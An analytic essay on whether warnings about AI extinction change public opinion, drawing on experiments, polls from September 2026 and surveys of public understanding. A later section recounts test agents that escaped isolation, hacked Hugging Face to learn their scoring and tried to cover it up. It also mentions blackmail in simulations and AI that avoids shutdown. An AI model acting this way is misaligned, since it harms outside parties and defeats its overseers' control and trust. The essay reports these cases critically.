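Five headlines are a weak test of alarming messages. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger one in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly wanted to know whether readers see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", and found that this made little or no difference. To check that a single reading session could change views at all, they added a group that read what they called the "Doomsday" packet.

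The seven- or eight-page Doomsday packet contained excerpts from three published texts: an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. All participants lived in the United States and had no background in computer science. The researchers kept only those who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, which left 97 readers of the packet. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products.

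All participants answered questions before and after reading. The table gives the average change on five-point scales. Each neutral topic has two figures because half its readers got the version with human terms and the other half got the version without them.

| Belief | Doomsday | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.13, +0.13 | +0.10, +0.05 |
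| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.18, +0.27 | +0.16, +0.13 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29, −0.41 | −0.75, −0.69 |

Hou and colleagues judged the changes by Bayes factors instead of p-values. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = P(data if there was a change) / P(data if there was no change).

A value of 1 means that the data fit both hypotheses equally well. The researchers treated values between 1/3 and 3 as weak or inconclusive evidence, values above 3 as moderate evidence of a change, and values above 10 as strong evidence. If someone initially thought a change and no change were equally likely, a factor of *B* makes the probability of a change *B* / (*B* + 1).

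The Bayes factor for safety testing was 36.87, so the probability of a change would be about 97%. For AI's effect on society it was 147,324, which makes a change almost certain. That factor is some 4,000 times larger than the one for safety testing, but the effect was only slightly bigger (0.40 points against 0.32), because a Bayes factor measures how sure one can be that something changed and is a poor guide to how much it changed. For loss of control the factor was 0.682, which would put the probability of a change at 41%, so the data are too weak to decide.

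Participants answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading the packet, a flaw in the result that the Bayes factor cannot reveal. Beforehand, they said how far testing can eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and protect people from harm. Afterwards, they said how far it can prevent misuse, false statements and unexpected outcomes. If people trust testing less on the second set of topics, their scores would fall even if the packet had no effect.

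The other groups answered the same questions, so their results show the effect of switching question sets on its own. Their confidence rose by about 0.18 on average, evidently because the second set was easier to agree with or because the neutral texts were reassuring. Either way, readers of the Doomsday packet ended up about half a point lower than if they had changed like everyone else. The flaw therefore seems to have hidden part of the packet's effect.

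The same comparison gives a hint, though only a hint, that the Doomsday packet raised fear of losing control of AI. The questions changed here too, and they became much harder to agree with. One statement beforehand was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while one afterwards was that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among readers of the Doomsday packet. It fell by 0.15 to 0.61 points less for them than for the neutral groups, depending on whether the comparison is with people who had read about language models or about film recommendations, which hardly bring loss of control to mind. Hou and colleagues did not publish a test of this comparison.

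The researchers' claim that the Doomsday packet led people to describe a chatbot in more human terms should be set aside. Participants also described a picture of a person talking to a chatbot, and the researchers counted how often they wrote about the chatbot in human terms. They report "strong evidence" that the packet increased this, with a Bayes factor of 2.671. By their own convention that factor is inconclusive, and they treat a factor of 2.60 for another question in the same group as inconclusive. For someone who started at even odds, 2.671 gives a 73% probability of a change.

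The results from the packet offer little support for the distraction hypothesis. People who read it lost confidence that testing can prevent false statements and misuse, which are present problems. But the packet was not only about extinction, since Hinton also worried in the *New York Times* article about a flood of false information online.

### An evening at Harvard

The audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 heard the strongest warning in any of these studies. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions last. In surveys before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies go on "largely unimpeded". About 180 people came, and 89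 completed both surveys.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote themselves, reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. These figures are the midpoints of answer bands 20 points wide, so a person who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having gone from 50% to 70%. The median makes the same jump if the middle person in the ranking crosses into the next band. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the attendees chose the same band both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down.

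People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average increase of 12 points. The average increase was 10 points among people with moderate exposure and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

Two experts changed their estimates, which is too few to show that experts see through the argument. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, both would have lowered it one time in four. The overall pattern could mean that the talk gave people reasons they had not already considered, since someone who has read the book has already taken its arguments into account. It could also mean that newcomers are easily swayed by a confident speaker. Kestin and Soares point out that people whose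 estimates changed also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign of real learning, but a good salesman can also change people's minds and make them more confident.

The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room full of people who take them seriously. Attendees may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, though the poll was anonymous. Of those who answered the first survey, 40 had no matching response in the second, and people who disliked the talk may have left before it. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about human extinction. A random group of citizens might have changed their views more, because fewer of them would already know the arguments, or less, because more of them would reject the premise.

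### Warnings about ordinary risks

A warning can be effective without mentioning extinction. Hou and colleagues chose alarming texts for their check partly because of an experiment by Palm and colleagues (2025). In May 2024, Palm's team surveyed a sample of about 3,000 adults that matched the US population on age, education and other traits. Some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI for health, work, safety and education. Others read an equally long one on its risks in those areas, such as pupils never learning to write properly. A control group read only a definition of AI.

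On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on daily life by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. The article about risks also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits had no detectable effect on support for regulation. The article about risks therefore had the stronger effect, but one pair of articles cannot establish that bad news generally does.

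Reading the bad news also made people 0.22 points more inclined to say that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones. Palm and colleagues call this a loss of trust in science, which is a broad label for answers to a single question. The effect could still add to the doubts Americans already have about AI scientists, which cautious experts may not want.

An earlier American experiment did include one sentence about extinction. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested a "Pandora's box" message, which said that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Palm and colleagues report that 55% of those who read it supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message. Adding pictures of menacing film robots beside the text made no difference.

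### How large the effects are and how long they last

One can compare effects measured on different scales by expressing each as a share of its scale's range.

| Study | Warning | Belief measured | Shift towards alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | AI can cause existential harm | 3–7% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | An hour of talk and discussion | Probability of catastrophe | 6% |
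| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages | AI is good for society | 10% |
| Palm and colleagues | One article on ordinary risks | AI will improve daily life | 13% |

All four shifts are toward alarm, and none is very large. The two shifts in people's general opinion of AI are larger than the two that concern catastrophe. Warnings may more readily make people dislike AI than expect extinction, but the texts and audiences differed too much to be sure, and Palm's article was not about extinction.

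Nobody knows how long these effects last, because every team measured beliefs in the same session as the warning. Suppose a warning shifts a belief by 7% of the scale and half of the effect wears off each week. After a month, the shift would be less than 0.5%. But someone who heard a new warning every week would level off at a shift of 14% (7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + ...). The same experimental result could therefore mean that public alarm fades or steadily grows, depending on how quickly the effect wears off and how often people hear warnings.

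The experiments also leave out most of what surrounds a warning in real life. Outside the Harvard event, participants heard no rebuttal, and no team varied who gave the warning. No team presented the same estimate in calm, urgent and apocalyptic wording, so the studies cannot show whether a warning's tone matters or only its content. They provide little evidence about behaviour. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI, but their article concentrates on beliefs.

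No one tested whether participants understood AI better afterwards. Hou and colleagues checked that people remembered what they had read, but a reader could correctly recall that an AI model had blackmailed an executive in a simulation without knowing how likely that is to happen outside one.

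## What happened to public opinion after the warnings of September 2026?

Polls from the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic found that most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Much of that worry predated his resignation. When pollsters repeated a question from earlier in the year, the answers had changed by only two or three points. The one large change, among American liberals, could have happened at any time since 2023.

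### From a resignation to a "hoax" post

Other insiders had already spoken up that summer before Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 and Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% a day later. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that more than 1,200 employees of the big American AI laboratories had signed a letter in late July asking for international coordination and a slowdown. The week before Coxon left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and halt advanced development until a new federal regulator had set rules, according to Common Dreams.

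*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's 12 September essay calling for a slowdown. President Trump responded two days later with his "hoax" posts, and Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that he argued a slowdown would give China an advantage. On 19 September, Trump announced that he would create an "Artificial Intelligence Force", according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

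Not all of Trump's allies agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* notes that Steve Bannon, who is close to the president, had called for federal action, as Sanders had. In Europe, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed a slowdown, while the French AI company Mistral rejected a pause. Clubic reports that Mistral, like David Sacks, accused its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent security incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition.

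### Why this warning spread

Geoffrey Hinton, a far more famous scientist than Coxon, had warned of the same danger in 2023. We can only guess why Coxon's resignation became such a large story, but two things had changed since then.

Listeners could connect the warnings of September 2026 to a real event, the hacking of Hugging Face that July. In 2023 the case for worry had rested mostly on arguments about systems that did not exist yet.

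The other was the reaction of powerful people. Companies normally deny such accusations, but within four days Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the industry to slow down. The president then attacked the idea, which let reporters cover a dispute between the White House and the country's most prominent technology executives less than two months before the midterm elections. By 20 September, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. That figure measures the reach of Amodei's appeal at least as much as Coxon's.

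Both explanations come from hindsight. If hardly anyone had noticed Coxon's post, that would be easy to explain too, for example by public fatigue after three years of similar warnings.

### What the pollsters found

The most widely reported poll was by Public First, a London firm, for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives its main results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed within two weeks. Quinnipiac's dates and sample size come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* describes a poll that Opinium ran in Britain for a radio station.

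| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% "moderate" | The Express Tribune |
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry | CBS News |
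| Ipsos for Reuters | 17–20 September | 1,277 US adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad | The Straits Times |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Opinium for LBC | Published in late September | UK adults | Change in own use of AI because of the warnings | Almost one in four had stopped or cut down | LBC |

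The three answers counted as alarm in Politico's poll add up to 63%, which most reports rounded up to "about two-thirds". The total falls to 37% without "moderate", which someone who has never thought about the subject might choose because it is in the middle of the scale. Landymore's headline says that the majority are "terrified", but the question was about the size of a risk, and people can call a risk moderate without worrying about it.

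Surprisingly many people (17%) chose "almost certain", given that at most 13% of surveyed AI researchers could have been that sure. Some of the 17% may have been expressing strong disapproval of AI, since a verbal scale does not require a number.

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to Irtafax, between 55% and 65% of respondents, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk, and an average of 12% across the six countries thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed. The broad worry is not limited to the United States, although near-certainty is more common there.

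Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm by themselves. Fifty-two percent said humans and 33% said AI agents. So the 73% who were concerned about human survival cannot all share Coxon's main fear. Many of them may have had terrorists or hostile governments in mind.

### The same public can give 46% or 76%

Small differences in the wording of a poll question can outweigh any effect of the news. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). Four months later another YouGov poll found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race, according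 to *Poll* (2023), a short item from the American radio station WIOD.

Some of that 30-point gap could reflect a real change in opinion, because the extinction statement by Hinton and others came out between the two polls. But when YouGov repeated its April question in November 2023, only 43% were concerned. The August poll covered registered voters instead of all adults, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap either. The main cause is probably that even someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can agree that AI "could someday pose a threat".

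Quinnipiac's 73% looks like a large rise from the 46% of April 2023 but no change from the August figures. The August comparison is fairer because Quinnipiac's wording, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", is closer to the August question.

Two days after Coxon resigned, YouGov's British survey *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether that outcome was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". This wording leaves no good answer for someone who thinks it possible but very unlikely.

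### Questions that pollsters repeated

Change is easier to see when a pollster asks the same question twice. The earlier Quinnipiac figure below comes from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and the split by ideology comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Belief among Americans | Earlier | September 2026 | Reported by |
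|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% | The Straits Times |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% | YouGov |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% | YouGov |

The three-point rise in the first row could be chance. If Ipsos interviewed as many people in August as in September, and both were simple random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be

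1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) ≈ 0.038,

or almost four points. It was still the highest reading since Ipsos began asking the question in March, so a small real increase is plausible.

Negative answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life did not rise at all after the warnings, but they had risen a lot before. Bloomberg Government describes the March figure as an "11% increase" since April 2025, presumably meaning 11 percentage points. Coxon did not cause that increase, since it came before the warnings. Neither of these two questions mentions extinction, though, and a person could grow more afraid of extinction while still finding a chatbot useful at work.

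The change among liberals is far too large to be chance and is the best evidence that concern about extinction has grown. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults and nobody else changed their minds, a 19-point rise among them would raise the national figure by about five points. But the two readings are three years apart. Between them, a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults found only 36% very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Concern seems to have fallen and then recovered, and the recovery could have started long before September 2026.

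In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally worried, but by September 2026 there was a gap of 17 points. President Trump rejects the warnings, and his party's voters are the ones who have not become more worried, as one would expect if people follow their leaders. The warnings may also have alarmed conservatives before Trump's posts reassured them, leaving no net change.

Even so, the fear is not yet partisan. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) shows that 17% of each group said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The main difference was that 26% of Harris voters called the risk "significant", compared with 17% of Trump voters.

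The jump was clearer in Britain in 2023. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported that, after six years of tracking, the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival had risen by ten points, in a year of both warnings and excitement about ChatGPT. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out after the warnings of September 2026, so the same thing may have happened again. The American figures of 46%, 43% and 36% are a reason not to assume that such a rise lasts.

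### Support for a pause

Headline support for a pause was lower after Coxon's resignation than in 2025, which could be read as a sign that the resignation sharply reduced it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67% in favour in the summer of 2025. A survey for the Future of Life Institute that year found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause. In September 2026, only 48% of Politico's respondents chose a pause.

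The wording of the questions explains most of this difference. Verasight asked whether people supported a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Its question mentioned that some experts had proposed the idea and gave no argument against it. Public First had people choose between a pause, because AI is already "good enough", and further development that could bring significant benefits. Some of the support for a pause disappears when the question mentions those benefits.

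Most people seem to want something milder than a halt. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. In Britain, 37% told Opinium that development of the most powerful systems should pause until there are stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted it to stop altogether.

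Most Americans already favored caution on AI before September. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 American voters preferred careful development to a rapid advance that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. In September 2026, 73% told Reuters/Ipsos that safe development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and Quinnipiac's figure for independent safety standards was 86%. The questions were worded too differently to show a change of a few points, but support was already high enough to leave little room for the warnings to increase it.

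The timing of another poll supports the same conclusion. Data for Progress reported on 9 September that more than two-thirds of likely voters backed the Sanders–Casar proposal, so most of its interviews must have taken place before anyone had read Coxon's post.

International competition divides people more. In France, 42.6% would accept falling behind in exchange for safer AI and 40.2% would not, Clubic reports, while about 53% of Britons and Canadians would accept it. Almost half of Trump voters told Public First that America must not fall behind, even if staying ahead means taking risks. Trump's argument about China therefore appeals to some voters, probably more than his claim that the danger is a hoax does.

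### Distrusted, but believed to be sincere

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% said they had no trust in them at all, 29% answered "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. Yet in the Politico poll, about half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

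These answers are consistent, because people can distrust Amodei's judgement, or his plans for their jobs, and still accept that he is frightened. Only about a quarter of the public believed the warnings were marketing. The figure was almost the same in France (25.4%), though it reached 34.2% among people aged 25 to 34.

The Express Tribune says the question was about AI leaders, while Clubic says it was about the laboratories' employees. The difference matters because a chief executive has a product to sell, unlike a researcher who has just resigned.

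Many people also distrusted the companies before the warnings. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down slightly from 31% the year before. In May 2026, large majorities told CBS News (2026) that AI companies encourage the use of AI to gain power and replace workers. The companies' low standing after September is therefore poor evidence that the warnings, or the attacks on the people who gave them, damaged anyone's reputation.

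### Did Britons stop using AI?

Opinium's poll is unusual because it asked about behaviour. Almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of stark warnings about the threat to humanity. Among people aged 18 to 34, the share was around a third. The great majority had cut down rather than stopped. Opinium's Priya Minhas told LBC that the warnings from inside the industry were "cutting through".

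However, people are bad at identifying the causes of their own behaviour. Anyone uneasy about relying on a chatbot may also be tempted to give a flattering answer to the question. Many Britons had been uneasy for some time. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes an earlier King's College London survey in which 48% said they would rather avoid AI and 41% were afraid of it.

If a quarter of all adults cut down on AI, as Opinium's result suggests, the share of users who did so must be even larger, because people who never used it could not cut down. A change of that size should be visible in the companies' traffic figures, which would be better evidence than people's memories. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported in late October that half of Britons still used AI every week, and that concern did not seem to be stopping them. Both results could be true, since someone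 who went from daily to weekly use would be counted in each. In the United States, use had been growing before the warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. If British use was growing too, the total could have risen even while some people cut back.

### A warning or a break-in?

Americans were still concerned a month later. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on 8 October that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Trump's refusal had not persuaded most people either, as 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, though few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.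 The poll came before the more frightening statements that Paul Christiano and others made in November, so it cannot show how those statements affected opinion.

Even polls that repeated a question exactly could not show that Coxon and Hubinger caused a change in opinion, because the hacking incidents were in the news during the same weeks. Quinnipiac introduced its results with a reference to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". If concern had risen from 40% to 46% between August and late September, for example, the polls could not show how much of the increase was due to the break-ins and how much to the resignation.

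Daily interviews would have helped separate the effects of the main events, which fell on different days. A jump on 9 September would have pointed to Coxon as the cause, and one on 13 September to Amodei. Politico's interviews ran from 13 to 15 September, so some people answered before Trump's "hoax" post and some after it, but the published totals don't separate the two groups.

Comparing people who had heard of the resignation with people who had not would be less useful, because those who follow AI closely were already more worried. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about human extinction, against 36% overall. An earlier YouGov survey found the same concern among 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often and 37% of those who never used them. To isolate the effect of the news, pollsters would have had to question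 the same people before and after 8 September.

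## Do people who fear AI understand the technical risk?

A poll can show that people fear AI without showing whether they understand it. Most Americans do not know how a chatbot produces its answers, probably including many who fear AI. But the most common mistaken beliefs give people reasons to trust AI, so ignorance does not explain the fear well. In the best available comparison, people who knew more about what AI can do worried more, though the test of their knowledge had a serious flaw.

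### What a layperson would need to grasp

*Public understanding* means how well people without technical training can explain how AI might cause harm and how strong the evidence is. It doesn't require knowing the mathematics of neural networks. A person who understood four ideas could follow most of the debate.

The first is that training can produce behaviour nobody specified, as it did with the agent that kept going to the coin's old spot. Someone who thinks programmers write an AI system's behaviour line by line will conclude that any dangerous behaviour is either deliberate or easy to delete.

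People also need to distinguish misuse from loss of control. A criminal who uses AI to plan an attack wants the harm, but loss of control could happen even if nobody wanted it. The two also need different remedies, because keeping criminals away from a powerful model does not stop it from misbehaving inside the company that built it. Most people could choose when Quinnipiac asked which danger worried them more, but choosing from a list is easier than explaining the difference.

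A system can pass many safety tests and still be unsafe. A model that fails 0.3% of the time would still pass 1,000 safety tests in a row about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). If people then used it a million times a day, it would fail about 3,000 times a day. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Readers of the "Doomsday" packet came to trust safety testing less, but they could have done so without learning about these limits.

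An estimate of AI risk depends on assumptions. A person who hears "10%" should know to ask what event it refers to, by what date, and what the speaker assumes about regulation and technical progress.

### What Americans know about chatbots

Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* reports that in a May 2023 quiz of 5,101 adults, 32% knew that systems such as ChatGPT produce answers from word patterns learned from internet text. Another 53% said they were not sure.

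A later survey asked more questions about how chatbots work. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025 and published the data, which the education researcher Mishra (2026) analysed in *How do people think AI works?*

| Question | Correct answer | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write text and answer questions (86%) | Play video games or control robots (5% each) |
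| How did they learn to write? | By reading huge amounts of text (39%) | Programmers wrote rules for them (33%) |
| What happens when one answers a question? | It guesses which words should come next (28%) | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up (51%) | The AI creates images in its mind (21%) |

The 28% in the third row is barely above the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four answers. It isn't evidence that knowledge has fallen since Pew's 32%, because Pew let people say they were not sure and the later poll apparently did not. Using chatbots does not seem to help. Only 27% of regular users answered the third-row question correctly, and users were slightly less likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is.

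These mistakes should make people calmer, because if programmers had written the rules, people would have little reason to expect behaviour that nobody intended. Mishra worries that people who think the answers come from a database will trust invented ones. But the survey questions he analysed were not about extinction, so they cannot show whether people who make these mistakes are less afraid of it.

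A correct description of how a chatbot works can still mislead people about its risks. Developers can connect a model that "guesses the next word" to software that carries out the model's instructions, and such a system could break into a company's computers. Someone who has learned only that the chatbot guesses the next word may think this is impossible.

### What people picture going wrong

Few Americans think of films first when they think of AI, though critics often blame films for the public's fear of it. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 which technology came to mind first when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. The survey did not ask what people think of when they hear that AI may kill everyone, and a person who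 associates "AI" with ChatGPT could still think of *The Terminator* then.

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues gave each of 960 American participants one of 24 everyday situations involving an imaginary chatbot, such as cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. Participants answered in their own words, and about half had to imagine for themselves what might go wrong. The most common answers were poor or unsatisfactory output (28%) and invented facts (27%). People rarely mentioned malicious use or the way companies collect data.

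Li and colleagues conclude that people notice the failures they encounter when they use AI themselves. That is plausible, but the study may exaggerate how much people overlook misuse. In most of the situations, participants had to imagine using the chatbot themselves, and few people would imagine themselves as criminals. The sample was also unusual, since 93% already used such tools.

In the same study, when participants explained their general opinion of AI's impact, those who mentioned risks mostly named broad social and environmental ones, such as job losses. When participants considered a specific situation, they also thought of injuries, financial losses and legal trouble. A survey that asks only about "AI" in the abstract may therefore miss much of what people know.

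The evidence is limited and all American, and none of these surveys asked people to explain how AI could cause human extinction. Long interviews on that question would reveal more than another quiz about chatbots.

### Do better-informed people worry more?

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, compares knowledge with concern directly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published it. The pollsters scored respondents out of 16 on their judgments of what AI can already do. They counted 12 or more as a high score (24% of respondents) and 7 or less as a low score (15%). The table shows what share of each group saw a possible result of superhuman AI as a good reason to develop it or not to develop it.

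| Reason | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against: humanity could go extinct | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Against: AI could become impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| For: AI could create abundance | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| For: AI could solve major scientific challenges | 69% | 67% | 59% |

High scorers were much more likely to see extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI. But the pollsters gave knowledge points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Researchers have seen versions of both behaviors in the laboratory, so these answers are defensible. They are also reasons to worry, so the score partly measures alarm. Two such answers could raise a person's score from moderate (11 points) to high (13 points).

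Low scorers were also less likely to accept the table's reasons *for* building superhuman AI, perhaps because many had no firm opinion. But a lack of firm opinions can explain only part of the pattern, since high and low scorers differed by 25 to 31 points on the two dangers and by 10 to 17 points on the two benefits. Better-informed people probably do worry somewhat more, but the survey cannot show how much more.

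People who called their own knowledge advanced or expert had different views. Of this group, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. Support was highest among people who work in AI (52%). They may be overconfident, know something about the technology that the quiz didn't measure, or have jobs to protect.

Self-assessments are therefore weak evidence of understanding, including those in the survey at Nate Soares's Harvard talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's confidence in its estimates rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nobody tested whether these newcomers could explain the argument they had just heard.

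### One break-in, three accounts

The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much a reader's understanding depends on who tells the story. An apocalyptic headline might read: "AI swarm escapes its makers, hacks a company and hides the evidence." A dismissive post might read: "Software built to hack things hacked something. OpenAI plans to sell shares next year and wants you to be impressed." (Both are invented.)

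OpenAI published its own account in August, along with a longer report by METR. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents and meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to communicate. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to work out how the test's scoring worked. The Nation describes their attempts at a cover-up. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face alerted it, according to the journalist Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*

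| Question | Belief after the headline | Belief after the post | What the investigations support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anything go wrong? | Yes, the AI turned on its makers | No, the AI did its job | Yes, the agents attacked a real company without permission |
| Why did the agents attack? | They wanted to be free | Someone told them to | Apparently to work out the scoring |
| Could people have prevented it? | No | There was nothing to prevent | Probably, since OpenAI failed to keep the agents apart and did not notice the attack |
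| Will AI wipe out humanity? | Yes, and soon | No | One break-in cannot settle that |

The headline is true but leaves out the test, so readers will probably imagine a motive from films. The post mentions the agents' purpose but not that nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Readers of either account would miss the most useful lesson, that a system can do serious damage without malice while pursuing an ordinary goal. Singal points out that people worried about AI have made this argument for years.

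Singal reports that OpenAI severely restricted METR's access, so METR may have missed something important. The motive attributed to the software, which left tens of thousands of messages, is an inference. The Nation describes many of the messages as excited, while noting that AI agents cannot feel excitement.

The Nation quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was describing how closely the incident resembled a takeover, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the figure for a 50% chance of one happening.

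Readers may also apply the story to the wrong systems. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes experiments in which an AI's autonomy led people to see it as more harmful. It also cites earlier findings that information about one AI's actions affects how people judge AI in general. Someone who reads about a "swarm" may therefore become wary of the chatbot that corrects her spelling, though the break-in provides little evidence about that chatbot.

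### What readers lose when writers chase attention

In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, the economist Serra-Garcia (2025) tested what happens when writers have a reason to seek attention. She hired 149 freelance writers, who wrote 595 short summaries of research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. One group earned a $5 bonus if a reader could answer questions about the research, another if a reader chose to read more, and a third if a reader expected the summary to be among the most shared.

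Writers who sought clicks or shares made no more factual errors than those who wrote informative summaries, but they left out more of the research. Informative summaries contained an average of 4.3 accurate pieces of information from the research, and the attention-seeking ones contained 0.6 to 0.8 fewer. The attention-seeking writers filled the space with their own material, often to make the topic feel relevant to the reader. They were also less likely to mention who or what the researchers had studied. That information appeared in 48% of the informative summaries, 39% of those written for clicks and 34% of those written for shares.

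Serra-Garcia then tested the summaries on 3,743 readers in several experiments. People who had an informative summary in front of them answered 57% of the questions correctly. The score was 5.5 points lower for summaries written for clicks and 6.8 points lower for those written for shares. But the summaries written for clicks also persuaded more people to read on, 25% instead of 20%, and people who read on learned much more. If they score 82% whichever summary they started from, the average scores are

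informative: 0.20 × 82 + 0.80 × 57 ≈ 62%

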